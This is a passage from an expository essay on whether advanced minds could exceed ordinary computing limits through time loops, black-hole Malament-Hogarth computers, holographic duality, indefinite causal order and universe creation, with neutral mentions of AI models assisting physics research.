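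Aaronson and colleagues reply that practically any theory with closed timelike curves has some difficulty of this kind, and that it doesn't stop anyone from defining what a loop computer can do. They also object that Bennett's group would allow only loops that receive no input from the rest of the universe, which hardly count as loops. This defends the mathematics well, but it wouldn't reassure someone who wanted to use the machine. Real questions result from earlier events, and if those events could have gone differently, it's unclear whether the question counts as a definite input or as part of a mixture.

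The post-selected model does better here because its surviving runs pair the first search with 2 and the second with 5, so the answer always fits the question. But the loop can change the odds of events that happened before anyone used it. If the first search had three correct answers and the second only one, three times as many runs of the first would survive, and the referee's fair coin would land on the first search in three-quarters of the surviving runs.

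### Simulations with photons

Physicists have imitated both kinds of loop in the laboratory. *Experimental Simulation of Closed Timelike Curves* (Ringbauer, Broome and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of a quantum bit that interacts with an older version of itself according to Deutsch's rule. Nothing traveled into the past, because a second particle played the part of the older version. An experimenter who knows the input can calculate the consistent state beforehand and prepare the second particle in that state.

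The simulation by Ringbauer and colleagues reproduced some strange predictions of Deutsch's theory, including one from *Localized closed timelike curves can perfectly distinguish quantum states* (2008). That paper argued that a loop could tell any set of states apart with certainty, even ones that aren't orthogonal, which would let an eavesdropper break common kinds of quantum encryption. But an eavesdropper doesn't know which state is coming, and Bennett's group calculated that the loop would then give no help.

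*Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (2010) reports a simulation of the rival model. The experimenters only had to discard the runs in which the final state didn't match the initial one. The simulation shows what the theory predicts, but it doesn't save any work, because simulating a search for a 256-bit key would mean discarding about 10^77 runs for each one kept.

### Hawking's case against time machines

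The physicist Stephen Hawking doubted that anyone could build a real loop. His *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992) considers an advanced civilization that tries to warp a finite region of space-time until closed timelike curves appear. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, this requires regions with negative energy, which is less energy than empty space has, so finite lengths of cosmic string, for example, could not make a time machine.

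Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy, such as that between two metal plates extremely close together. Moravec describes a design that uses this effect to hold open a wormhole, a tunnel through space-time, and turn it into a time machine. The plates would each have the area of the Earth's orbit and sit an atom's width apart.

Hawking argued that even a supply of negative energy probably wouldn't be enough to create a time machine. Just before the first closed path forms, light can travel around a path that almost returns to its starting point in space and time. Quantum fluctuations in empty space can do the same, so their effects build up and the energy density becomes very large. This energy curves space-time, which Hawking expected would stop the path from closing. He conjectured that the laws of physics always prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. Visser (2002),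 in *The quantum physics of chronology protection*, quotes his joke that a "Chronology Protection Agency" keeps the universe "safe for historians".

Hawking's proposal is still a conjecture, because the buildup of energy is greatest where physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity to calculate its effects. Deutsch saw no good reason to think closed timelike curves are impossible. If Hawking was right, however, greater intelligence wouldn't help a civilization build one.

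A mind would not have to build time loops if they already existed, as they do inside a rotating black hole according to Kerr's solution. But the mind would have to cross the event horizon to use one, and it could never send the answer back out.

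## Infinite computation near a rotating black hole

A rotating black hole might let a mind learn the result of an endless computation without sending anything into the past. The mind would leave a computer running outside and fall into the hole. Clocks run slower deeper in a gravitational field, so near the hole the mind would see the computer speed up. On the right path, it could receive signals from the computer's whole infinite future while only a finite time passed for the mind.

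This requires a Malament-Hogarth space-time. In such a space-time, the computer can follow a path along which a clock would tick forever, and the traveler can reach a single event where signals from every point on that path can arrive.

### Slowing the user instead of speeding up the computer

The mathematician Hermann Weyl observed that a machine that doubled its speed after every step would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time. No known physics allows such a machine, but relativity can instead slow down the person waiting for a computer to finish. Németi and Dávid (2006), in *Relativistic computers and the Turing barrier*, list four people who thought of this independently: István Németi in 1987, David Malament in 1988, Itamar Pitowsky in 1990 and Mark Hogarth in 1992. John Earman and John Norton named the space-times that make this possible after Malament and Hogarth, and examined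 what could go wrong in them.

Andréka, Madarász and colleagues (2017) explain in *Relativistic computation* why simpler arrangements fail. In one proposed by Pitowsky, a spaceship circles the Earth ever closer to the speed of light, so that a finite time passes on board while a computer on the ground runs for an infinite time. The acceleration would kill the passenger. Even if she survived, there would be no moment in her life when all of the computer's work was in the past. She would hear about a result if there was one, but she could never conclude from hearing nothing that there was none.

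A black hole that doesn't rotate won't work either. A traveler could lower herself toward the horizon in stages, so that successive hours outside lasted 1 hour, ½ hour, ¼ hour and so on for her, which adds up to 2 hours. But the force needed to hover grows without limit as she nears the horizon. If she falls freely instead, she hits the singularity before the later signals from outside can reach her.

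### The proposal of Etesi and Németi

*Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) uses a rotating black hole, which has two horizons. The horizons' radii are *m* ± √(*m*² − *a*²), where *m* is *GM*/*c*² and *a* measures the spin, from zero to a maximum of *m*. Anything that crosses the outer horizon has to keep moving inward until it crosses the inner one. Inside the inner horizon, an effect of the rotation that resembles centrifugal force overcomes gravity, and a traveler could again stay at a fixed distance from the center.

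Take a hole with the mass of ten billion Suns, roughly the largest that astronomers know of, and half the maximum spin. Its outer horizon has a radius of about 185 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and its inner horizon about 13 times. A hole this big has only weak tidal forces at its outer horizon, so the traveler would notice nothing as she crossed. The plan has five steps:

1. The traveler and the computer start together outside the hole and agree on a program and a coded signal.
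2. The computer goes into a stable circular orbit and runs the program for as long as it takes.
3. The traveler falls freely into the hole.
4. If the program ever stops, the computer sends the signal, which reaches her before she crosses the inner horizon.
5. If she crosses the inner horizon without receiving a signal, she knows that the program runs forever.

If she has too much angular momentum for her energy, she never enters the hole. If she has too little, she crosses a different part of the inner horizon, where she can receive signals from only a finite period of the computer's operation. On a suitable path through the example hole, she would get from the outer horizon to the inner one in less than a day by her own watch.

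The halting problem is hard because running a program can confirm that it stops, but no finite wait can confirm that it never will, since it might still stop later. The traveler's wait ends at the inner horizon, by which point the computer has run for an infinite time. If a signal arrives, she knows the program will finish, so she can run her own copy to get its output.

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program would test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it found an even number that isn't. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, but infinitely many remain. If the traveler heard nothing, she would know that the conjecture is true, but not why. Etesi and Németi's own example is a search for a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.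 If set theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

A computer that signals when it finds an answer cannot settle every question. The twin prime conjecture, for example, claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A search might keep finding pairs, but no single discovery would settle the conjecture, so the computer would never signal. Etesi and Németi show that a computer able to send two different signals can decide some problems harder than the halting problem. But relativistic computers could never compute every function on the whole numbers, because there are more such functions than possible descriptions of a machine.

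The proposal challenges the physical Church-Turing thesis, which *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) defines as the claim that no physically realizable device can compute something an ordinary computer can't. General relativity alone doesn't support the thesis, since the proposal is consistent with Einstein's equations. To refute the thesis, someone would have to show that the proposal also works with real matter, signals and black holes.

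### Signals squeezed into the last instant

The traveler receives signals from the computer's infinite future in a finite time, so they arrive ever closer together and at ever higher frequencies. Near the inner horizon of the example hole, the frequency doubles for about every three hours the computer waits before sending. A single radio photon that entered the hole two weeks after the traveler would hit her with about the energy of a few tonnes of TNT.

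Earman proved that, under fairly general conditions, a computer that signaled continuously would deliver infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends at most one short message, which carries finite energy, and that it can adjust for the increase in frequency when it transmits. Andréka and colleagues add a shield that lets only the agreed signal through, because starlight from the whole future of the universe would otherwise burn up the traveler.

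These replies work for any particular stopping time. But the program might stop at any time, and the signal's energy has no upper limit across all possible stopping times, so no fixed shield and detector could handle every case. Sending the signal at a lower frequency helps only up to a point, because waves much longer than the hole's width mostly bounce off it.

The traveler also runs out of time to notice the signal. In the example hole, a signal that enters about three weeks after her arrives less than a Planck time before she reaches the inner horizon. At 99.8 percent of the maximum spin, the same is true of a signal that enters about five years after her. Etesi and Németi concede that the plan might fail if the Planck time is the shortest meaningful time. They also cite a quantum limit on clocks, by which a clock that runs for a time *T* has an error of at least (*T* × *t*_P²)^(1/3),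 where *t*_P is the Planck time. They argue that the traveler could keep retuning her clock, because shorter times allow smaller errors. But once *T* is less than *t*_P, the error in this formula is larger than *T*, so the clock can't measure the time she has left.

Andréka and colleagues suggest avoiding light signals by having the computer send a messenger in a second spaceship, who would catch up with the traveler beyond the inner horizon. They believe that even a messenger who left extremely late could do this without unlimited acceleration, but they leave the proof for future work. JB Manchak has constructed a Malament-Hogarth space-time in which signals don't gain unlimited energy, so not all such space-times have this problem, but his result doesn't solve it for rotating black holes.

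### Whether the inner horizon survives

The compression also makes light and gravitational waves that fall in over the whole future of the outside universe pile up at the black hole's inner horizon. Roger Penrose realized that this could destroy the horizon. The traveler receives any signal before she reaches the horizon, but she can conclude that no signal is coming only once she gets there. If space-time ended at the horizon, she would be in the same position as Pitowsky's passenger, and the plan would no longer solve the halting problem.

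In 2002, Etesi and Németi relied on calculations by the physicist Amos Ori, who found that the curvature becomes infinite at the inner horizon but hardly changes the shape of a falling object. For a black hole of ten million solar masses and a disturbance a million years old, he estimated a relative distortion of at most 10^−55, which would stretch a person by far less than the Planck length. Ori and Lior Burko also found that the radiation might be survivable, although such energetic photons could create large numbers of new particles.

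Mathematicians have since made parts of this picture rigorous. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved that the metric, which determines distances and durations, remains continuous up to and across the inner horizon of a slightly disturbed rotating black hole. *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near i₊* (Gurriaran, 2026) proves that the curvature nevertheless becomes infinite there, with increasingly violent oscillations. It also proves that no continuation of space-time beyond the horizon can have a Lipschitz metric, one whose rate of change is bounded. The function √x behaves similarly at zero, where it is continuous but infinitely steep.

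This is the first proof that such a horizon is unstable under the full Einstein equations without any assumption of symmetry. It still has important conditions:

- It assumes that disturbances near the outer horizon fade in a particular way, roughly with the sixth power of time. Gurriaran expects this to hold in general, but it remains unproved.
- It covers only the part of the inner horizon that travelers reach if they fall in late in the hole's life.
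- It applies to empty space without dark energy. In models with a positive cosmological constant, the instability is much weaker.

*A note on the instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon under linearised gravitational perturbations* (Sbierski, 2026) strengthened an earlier result for small disturbances, for which the equations are simpler. That result does not depend on an unproved assumption about how typical disturbances fade, but it leaves out how disturbances affect one another.

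These results undermine the smooth geometry that Etesi and Németi used to work out the traveler's path, but they don't show that the horizon would kill her, since Ori's calculation already allowed for infinite curvature. Even in an undisturbed black hole, infinitely many continuations beyond the inner horizon satisfy Einstein's equations, so the past doesn't determine what she would find there.

Hogarth proved that in every Malament-Hogarth space-time, no complete description of the universe at one time can determine everything that happens in it. Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that this failure of determinism disappears in realistic conditions. If a strict enough form of the conjecture is true, realistic black holes can't do what Etesi and Németi need. Andréka and colleagues reply that many physicists don't require this kind of determinism. That is fair, but a world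 without complete determinism could still have an impassable inner horizon.

### Endless work with a finite hole and a finite computer

By Reilly and Lloyd's figures, the example hole would evaporate in about 2 × 10^97 years. After that, the computer would have nowhere to send its signal, so the absence of a signal would mean only that the program hadn't stopped before the hole evaporated. Etesi and Németi admit that evaporation might ruin the plan. *Black hole evaporation* (2009), a blog post by someone who wrote a book on computing beyond the ordinary limits, quotes a passage that raises the same objection. Adding matter to the hole would delay its evaporation, but if dark energy stays constant, only a finite amount of matter will ever be within reach.

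The computer also needs unlimited memory. With a fixed amount, it would eventually either stop or start repeating itself, and an ordinary computer with somewhat more memory could find out which in a finite time. Infinite time therefore adds nothing unless the memory can keep growing. The memory needed for the Goldbach search grows slowly as the numbers get longer, but it would eventually exceed any fixed supply.

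If dark energy stays constant, the computer would run out of energy, as Dyson's endlessly thinking mind would. Andréka and colleagues answer that astronomical measurements suggest a universe infinite in both time and space, but the computer could reach only a finite part of it.

Gualtiero Piccinini has objected that a machine running forever is certain to break down eventually. This is especially serious because a broken computer sends no signal, just like one whose program never stops. The traveler can check for a false alarm by repeating the calculation, but she can't tell whether a missing signal means the computer broke. Andréka and colleagues propose a growing fleet of self-reproducing robots that keep restarting the computation, so that later robots can correct earlier failures. This could make the risk small if the fleet never dies out, but it needs even more matter and energy than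 a single computer.

If the computation is finite, the traveler doesn't need to enter a black hole. She could hover outside one for a while, or travel close to the speed of light and return, and find that her computer had worked for a million years. She could then tell other people the answer.

### An answer that stays inside

Once the traveler crosses the outer horizon, she cannot tell anyone outside what she learns. Pitowsky imagined that she would die happy, knowing the answer. Németi and Dávid are more hopeful, because a rotating black hole's singularity is a ring that she could avoid. She could bring her colleagues in a large ship, found a society inside, and perhaps come out in another universe. These possibilities rely on the idealized solution beyond the inner horizon, where the new results give the least reason to trust it.

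Other Malament-Hogarth space-times would let the user stay at home. In anti-de Sitter space-time, which has a negative cosmological constant, she could send the computer far away, where time passes faster, and wait for its signal. Our universe is not of this kind, since its expansion is accelerating. Other examples are purely mathematical. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes one in which Hogarth removes a point from flat space-time and stretches the path toward it until it is infinitely long.

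Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, lists this kind of computing among the reasons black holes might attract advanced civilizations. But it would give a civilization outside the hole no advantage. The civilization's computer runs at the usual speed, unlike Lloyd's black-hole computer, and the civilization must supply it with power and memory forever without hearing what the traveler concluded.

A superintelligence could send a copy of itself into the hole with a long list of questions and a different signal for each. If everything worked, the copy would learn things that no ordinary computation could establish. But it would have to choose all its questions before it crossed the outer horizon, and the original could never use the answers to design a better successor.

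## Computing with whatever underlies space-time

Black holes also give physicists a reason to suspect space-time isn't fundamental. By Lloyd's figures, the number of bits a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, so the number of bits is proportional to its surface area. A black hole of twice the radius holds four times as many bits, whereas a ball of memory chips of twice the radius holds eight times as many. Most physicists think nothing can hold more bits than a black hole of the same size. If so, a region of space has far fewer independent parts than its volume suggests, and one of its dimensions may be a by-product of something simpler.

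### A theory with gravity that matches one without it

The best-developed version of this idea is holographic duality. In 1997, the physicist Juan Maldacena conjectured that a quantum theory of gravity in a certain kind of universe is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on that universe's boundary, which has one dimension fewer. *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) describes the "dictionary" that translates states and measurements between the two theories.

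Such a universe resembles the inside of a tin can, with time running along the can's length. One theory describes the interior, where there is gravity, and the other describes the wall, where there is none. An apple near the wall corresponds to a small disturbance on the wall, which spreads out as the apple falls toward the middle.

A place in the interior doesn't correspond to a single place on the wall. In the simplest case, if you divide the wall into three equal parts, no single part contains the information about an object at the center, but any two parts together contain all of it. Distances in the interior depend on entanglement, the quantum correlations between parts of the wall. The smallest interior surface separating two parts grows with the entanglement between them. Without any entanglement, that surface would shrink to nothing and the interior would split into disconnected pieces.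 The interior space is emergent in the sense that its structure depends on this entanglement.

The duality applies to anti-de Sitter universes, and ours isn't one. Our universe has no such wall if its expansion keeps accelerating forever. *Some HEP-TH News*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, quotes the journalist Charlie Wood as saying that physicists have tried to adapt the duality to universes like ours "for decades, with limited success". Nobody knows whether our universe has a description of this kind.

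*Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) describes two other proposals, neither of which needs a wall. Andrei Sakharov proposed that gravity results from quantum fluctuations of matter, and Erik Verlinde proposed that it is a statistical effect, like the pull of a stretched rubber band.

### Why emergent doesn't mean escapable

The theory of the can's interior and the theory of its wall describe the same events, so each thought of a mind in the can is also a change on the wall that follows the wall's laws. The mind couldn't escape to the wall because it is already there. A mind that understood what space-time emerges from might find new ways to compute, but only within the limits of the underlying theory.

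In holographic duality, the underlying theory is ordinary quantum mechanics with an ordinary time, and it describes the boundary of space-time. A quantum computer could in principle simulate the boundary, which suggests that gravity adds nothing to what computers can do. But the dictionary relating the boundary to the interior might be so complicated that translating the result would take exponentially long. In that case, a computer in the interior might be much faster than any quantum computer at some tasks.

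Kubicki, May and Pérez-Garcia (2023), in *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes*, used the wall to prove that some computations can't happen inside a black hole. They imagine dropping data into the hole from one side and a computer with a program from the other. The computer may use any quantum-gravitational effect. Since the wall's laws don't depend on the program, the arrangement amounts to a fixed machine that takes a program and data as input.

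For a certain family of operations on *n* quantum bits, such a machine's average chance of success is at most proportional to the program's length divided by 2^*n*. This is unsurprising for most of these operations, which are too complicated for a short program to describe. But if the operations are listed in a standard order, the first one that the machine can't perform reliably does have a short description, because the wall's laws and the hole's initial state have short descriptions too. The computer can therefore hold complete instructions for that operation and still be unable to carry it out reliably.

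A black hole with 10^77 bits, roughly the number for one with the Sun's mass, would rule out some operations on just a few hundred quantum bits, but Kubicki and his colleagues estimate that an ordinary quantum computer would need at least about 2^(10^77) steps to perform one of these operations. The theorem shows that emergent space-time doesn't allow unlimited computing, but it doesn't rule out a machine much better than a quantum computer.

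### What an observer might learn behind a horizon

A puzzle about wormholes suggests that the inside of a black hole might be such a machine. In an anti-de Sitter universe, a wormhole can connect two black holes, and according to general relativity it keeps growing for a time that is exponentially long in the holes' entropy. But everything that is easy to measure on the wall soon settles down. Leonard Susskind proposed that the wormhole's volume corresponds to the complexity of the wall's state, which is the smallest number of simple steps needed to produce that state.

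Bouland and colleagues argue that complexity is extremely hard to measure. Suppose somebody disturbs the wall at intervals with small random "shocks", each affecting one quantum bit. If each shock has at least two possible forms, a hundred shocks allow at least 10^30 histories. In a simplified model, the number of steps needed to distinguish the resulting state from a completely random one doubles with every two shocks. They conjecture that real black holes behave similarly, so that nobody can quickly tell how long the state has been evolving without knowing the pattern of shocks.

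Yet the volume of a wormhole is easy to calculate from its geometry. No single observer inside could measure it, but someone who simulated the interior could combine what several observers would see. If the dictionary were quick to use and a quantum computer could simulate the interior efficiently, one could translate two states of the wall into wormholes, simulate both and see which was larger. This would distinguish states that are supposed to be indistinguishable. So either the dictionary is exponentially complex, or quantum gravity can do things that a quantum computer can't do efficiently. The second possibility would contradict the quantum extended Church-Turing thesis, which says that no physical process can efficiently solve a problem that a quantum computer can't.

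Susskind found an example in which one observer would be enough. *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (Susskind, 2020) considers two people, Alice and Bob, at opposite ends of a wormhole. Bob makes a small disturbance, which becomes a shock wave close to the horizon on Alice's side. If Alice jumps in while the complexity is decreasing, she hits a wall of enormous energy. If she jumps in later, while the complexity is growing more slowly than normal, she meets a weaker wave. If she waits until growth is normal, she notices nothing. She can therefore tell almost at once whether growth is normal, while Susskind expects an outsider to need exponentially long.

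The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who defends the thesis, concluded that one of Susskind's assumptions must be wrong. Susskind instead restricts the thesis to systems that can still communicate with the boundary of space. Alice can't do so after she crosses the horizon, so what she learns doesn't violate the thesis. Susskind adds that information can sometimes get out of a wormhole through a form of quantum teleportation, and he therefore predicts that nobody can use this method to get Alice's result out efficiently.

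The prediction protects the thesis, but no one has derived the prediction from a theory of quantum gravity. The example also relies on Susskind's conjecture about volume and complexity. Even if the conjecture is true, Alice learns only a fact about her own wormhole. To break a code this way, a mind would also have to make the hole's growth depend on the key without knowing the key.

### Computers without a fixed order of steps

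In *Quantum gravity computers*, Hardy (2008) looked for extra computing power in the order of events. In general relativity, matter determines which events can influence which others. In quantum mechanics, anything that can vary can also be indefinite. Hardy therefore expects quantum gravity to allow indefinite causal structure, in which there is no fact about whether one event could have influenced another. A computer that exploited this would not go through a sequence of steps.

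Hardy's tentative example consists of many small probes in a cloud of particles such as photons. Each probe weighs about 20 micrograms, light enough for quantum effects and perhaps heavy enough for gravitational ones. Four satellites broadcast the time, and the four readings a probe receives serve as its location. The program sets the readings at which each probe emits a pulse of light, and the output is a record of which probes detected light, and where. Memory and running time aren't separate in such a machine, so Hardy measures the resources a computation needs by the number of locations it uses.

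Hardy gives two reasons why this machine might beat a quantum computer. Some influences would run backward relative to any time an outsider chose, which might give the machine "some insight into its future state". It would also be hard to simulate, because the simulator couldn't summarize everything so far in a compact description of the present. But he doesn't expect it to solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve. If the theory's equations are known, an ordinary computer can calculate the probability of each output and pick one at random, though this may take a very long time.

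He also doubts that one quantum gravity computer could imitate all the others. An ordinary computer can imitate others because any component can be built from many simpler ones. But a component built from many parts is larger, and at larger scales the causal order probably becomes definite again. A mind that relied on indefinite causal order might therefore be impossible to copy onto different hardware with the same internal structure.

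### Two operations in both orders

The quantum switch, the simplest device that applies operations in an indefinite order, doesn't need gravity. It applies two operations, A and B, to a particle, and a control qubit sets their order. If the control is 0, A comes first, and if it is 1, B comes first. If the control is in a superposition of 0 and 1, the order is in a superposition too.

Suppose A and B are half-turns of a quantum bit about two perpendicular axes. Reversing their order reverses the sign of the quantum state, which nobody can detect by examining the quantum bit alone. In the switch, this reversal leaves the control in a combination with a minus sign instead of a plus, and a measurement can distinguish the two. One use of each operation is therefore enough to find out whether reversing the order changes the sign. A quantum circuit with a fixed order has to use at least one of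 them twice.

In *Computational advantage from quantum-controlled ordering of gates* (2014), Araújo, Costa and Brukner extended this to *n* operations, which can be applied in *n*! different orders. A larger switch solves their problem with *n* uses, while the best fixed-order method known at the time needed on the order of *n*². With a thousand operations, that is about a thousand uses instead of a million. But *n*² was not a proven minimum, and in *Reassessing the computational advantage of quantum-controlled ordering of gates* (2021), Renner and Brukner gave a fixed-order method that compares the operations in pairs and combines the results. It takes on the order of *n*√*n* uses, or about 32,000 for a thousand operations. For the only version of the problem known to have solutions for every *n*, it takes on the order of *n* log *n*, or about 10,000.

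The same two physicists then found related tasks with a provable gap. In *Experimentally feasible computational advantage from quantum superposition of gate orders* (2021), they proved that any fixed-order method needs at least 2*n* − 1 uses. The best one they know needs on the order of *n* log *n*. The proven saving is only about a factor of two, but these tasks require only operations on single quantum bits, whereas the earlier problem requires systems with at least *n*! distinguishable states, or 3.6 million for ten operations.

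The advantage is much larger if the operations are noisy. If at least one of the operations is reversible, a fixed-order circuit can imitate the two-operation switch exactly with three uses in total. Bavaresco, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Can the quantum switch be deterministically simulated?*, proved that one extra use of each operation isn't enough in general. In November 2026, *Simulating the quantum switch with quantum circuits is impossible* and Li's *Infinite or indefinite* both showed that no finite number of uses is enough.

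Li's proof supposes that some fixed-order circuit reproduces the switch with *q* uses of each operation. The circuit must then also work for operations that usually do nothing. Li uses this to derive a circuit that uses each operation only once and behaves like the switch with probability 1/*q*². But no fixed-order circuit can do that, however small the probability. Even approximating the switch well takes a number of uses that grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits.

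Li also describes the practical task of telling apart two kinds of noise that look the same on standard measures. At a given noise level, the switch needs the same number of tests however many quantum bits there are, while the minimum for a fixed-order method doubles with every 16 quantum bits added.

All these results concern how many times a device must be used when its workings are unknown. A programmer who has a description of both operations can write an ordinary quantum program that runs them in either order, depending on a control bit. The switch therefore saves work in testing unknown devices, which is different from solving problems that quantum computers cannot solve.

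### What the experiments show

Physicists have built quantum switches with light. In a typical experiment, a photon takes two paths at once, one through device A and then B, the other through B and then A. Shmueli (2026), in *What Can Be Computed with Indefinite Causal Structure?*, notes that several experiments have ruled out a random mixture of the two orders. Newer experiments violate inequalities similar to Bell's inequalities, which are the standard test for entanglement. These conclusions depend on assumptions about the equipment, so loopholes may remain.

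Critics and defenders accept the same measurements but disagree mainly about what counts as an event. A photon can reach device A early on one path or late on the other, and the same is true of device B. Critics therefore count four possible events in an ordinary space-time, and regard the experiment as a simulation of indefinite order. Defenders answer that each device acts on the photon only once and that there is no record of when. The critics' point matters more here because the photon, the devices and the laboratory are all in a definite space-time.

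A stronger test would use gravity. *A map of indefinite causal order* (2025) includes proposals that put different space-times in superposition. In one such experiment, which nobody has done, a heavy object in two places at once would slow nearby clocks differently depending on its position, so its position could determine which of two timed operations came first.

Researchers also disagree about some of the switch's advantages. Two channels that each erase all the information passing through them can still carry a message if a switch combines them, but later work found that arrangements with a fixed order can reduce noise as well or better.

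### How much such a computer could do

The switch is only one of the arrangements that quantum theory might allow. In 2012, Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner described all the ways to connect a set of laboratories, in no assumed order, so that quantum mechanics holds inside each one. The probabilities of the results must make sense whatever the laboratories do, which rules out contradictions like the grandfather paradox.

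In *Quantum computation with indefinite causal structures* (2017), Araújo, Guérin and Baumeler proved that these arrangements are equivalent to a restricted kind of post-selected time loop, in which the same share of runs must survive post-selection for every input and every choice of operations. This restriction prevents the loop from changing the odds of earlier events, which other post-selected loops can do.

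They also showed that such computers can efficiently solve only problems in PP, the class that also limits unrestricted post-selected loops. An ordinary computer could solve the same problems with a reasonable amount of memory and enormous time, so the halting problem remains out of reach. If everything in the laboratories is classical and deterministic, the limit is lower, and the computer can efficiently solve only problems for which every answer, yes or no, has exactly one short proof of a given form. One example is whether a number has a prime factor below a million, since the number's unique list of prime factors proves the answer either way.

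Nobody knew whether the quantum version could beat an ordinary quantum computer. In October 2026, Shmueli showed that the quantum version could efficiently solve every problem in NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as searching for a secret key.

Shmueli's method uses quantum teleportation. Someone who prepares the right quantum state can later use it to apply a particular operation to new data, but only if a random string of bits comes out as all zeros. Otherwise the result is scrambled. For a 256-bit key, the string has 512 bits, so it would almost never come out as all zeros. The circuit adds the string to the bits going around a loop. Those bits have to come back unchanged, which is possible only if the string is all zeros.

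The operation he uses swaps zero with the correct key and leaves everything else alone. A circuit that can check keys is enough to prepare the necessary state, so nobody has to know the key in advance. Measuring the state directly would have only a 2 in 2^256 chance of revealing the key, but with the loop, a single use turns zero into the key.

It's doubtful that nature would allow this. One proposed requirement is that any physically possible arrangement must be part of a larger reversible one. Shmueli's arrangement meets this requirement, but the reversible version he describes has the key built into it. He doesn't know whether anyone could build a reversible version without the key.

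He also gives a fully reversible method for a different problem, which concerns a cube in many dimensions with an arrow on every edge. The arrows are arranged so that each face has exactly one corner where all its arrows point inward, and the task is to find that corner for the whole cube. The best known quantum algorithms take exponential time, while Shmueli's method needs one use of a small circuit with loops. If the problem is hard for quantum computers, this answers Hardy's question in favor of indefinite order, at least within the mathematical model.

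The model counts only the size of the circuit that describes the loops, on the assumption that the loops close in nature without using further resources. Experiments have tested only the switch, so they provide no evidence for this assumption. Without such loops, the circuit would only describe a very difficult computation.

### A theory of gravity developed with an AI model

We would need a theory of quantum gravity to know which of these arrangements are possible, and physicists haven't agreed on one. In November, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a theory for four-dimensional space-times without matter. It starts from Einstein's theory and applies quantum rules to the gravitational field on the surfaces that light rays trace out, rather than deriving space-time from something simpler.

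Chandrasekaran calculates a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual approximation gives infinity. He also derives the standard formula for black hole entropy. His most relevant claim is that a region of limited size has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If this is right, no machine in such a region could have unlimited memory, whatever space-time is made of.

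Chandrasekaran lists a Stanford affiliation and also works at OpenAI. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he spent months working with the company's model GPT-6 Astra, which helped with some of the calculations and proofs. In a talk that October about using AI agents in his research, he had said the scientist's role is to choose the question and the physical assumptions and judge the results.

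Other physicists have been largely unimpressed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim thinks the paper solves none of the serious problems, and that the mathematician Peter Woit dismisses it as a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, points out that it contains work that would once have taken years.

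AI models have done better in this field when experts had a way to check the answer. In September 2026, Claude used known methods to complete an extremely long calculation of how particles scatter in a simplified theory, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated the result. No comparable test exists for a new theory of gravity.

The Russian news article *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarizes a critic's review that makes a more specific objection. In general relativity, the laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory has this property too, without proving that any consistent theory can have it and also meet his other requirements. Chandrasekaran uses the same property to show that a region has finitely many states, so that limit depends on the assumption.

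## New universes, and the proposal that advanced minds withdraw from this one

A mind that can't get outside space-time might still create more of it. Since the 1980s, physicists have studied what this would take. Much of the answer comes from general relativity and doesn't require a full theory of quantum gravity. The rest comes from inflation, the physicist Alan Guth's 1980 theory that the very early universe briefly expanded at an enormous rate.

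### A universe from ten kilograms

Inflation needs a hypothetical state of matter known as a false vacuum, whose energy density stays the same as it expands. Suppose a false vacuum fills a cylinder with a piston. Pulling the piston out increases the volume of false vacuum without lowering its density, so the cylinder contains more energy, which has to come from whoever is pulling. The false vacuum therefore pulls the piston inward, which means its pressure is negative.

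In general relativity, pressure produces gravity, as mass does. The gravity that slows an expanding universe is proportional to ρ + 3p/c², where ρ is the density and p is the pressure. In a false vacuum, p is −ρc², so the sum is −2ρ. Gravity then pushes things apart, and space expands exponentially until the false vacuum decays into hot ordinary matter.

Inflation greatly reduces the mass needed to start a universe. In *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, Guth estimates that without inflation, someone assembling our universe one second after the Big Bang would need about 10^32 times the mass of the Sun. With inflation, a speck of false vacuum 10^-24 centimeters across, with a mass of about 10 kilograms, is enough. This doesn't violate energy conservation because the negative energy of the gravitational field cancels the energy of the new matter as the universe grows.

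Ten kilograms of matter is easy to obtain, but the speck would be about 10^60 times as dense as an atomic nucleus, and no foreseeable technology could produce such a density. Guth imagines that a distant civilization has produced it, and asks whether the laws of physics would then allow that civilization to create a new universe.

Alan Guth, Steven Blau and Eduardo Guendelman had already worked out where the new universe would go. The false vacuum's repulsive gravity should make it grow, but the higher pressure of the space around it should squeeze it. The solution is that the false vacuum grows by creating new space instead of taking any from its surroundings, like a balloon swelling on the far side of a narrow neck. From our side it looks like a small black hole.

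The neck is a wormhole that pinches off in about 10^-35 seconds, according to Guth's *A Universe in Your Backyard* (1996). Even light would cover only about a third of the speck's original width in that time. Once the neck pinches off, the new universe is completely separate from ours.

### An obstacle, and a way to tunnel past it

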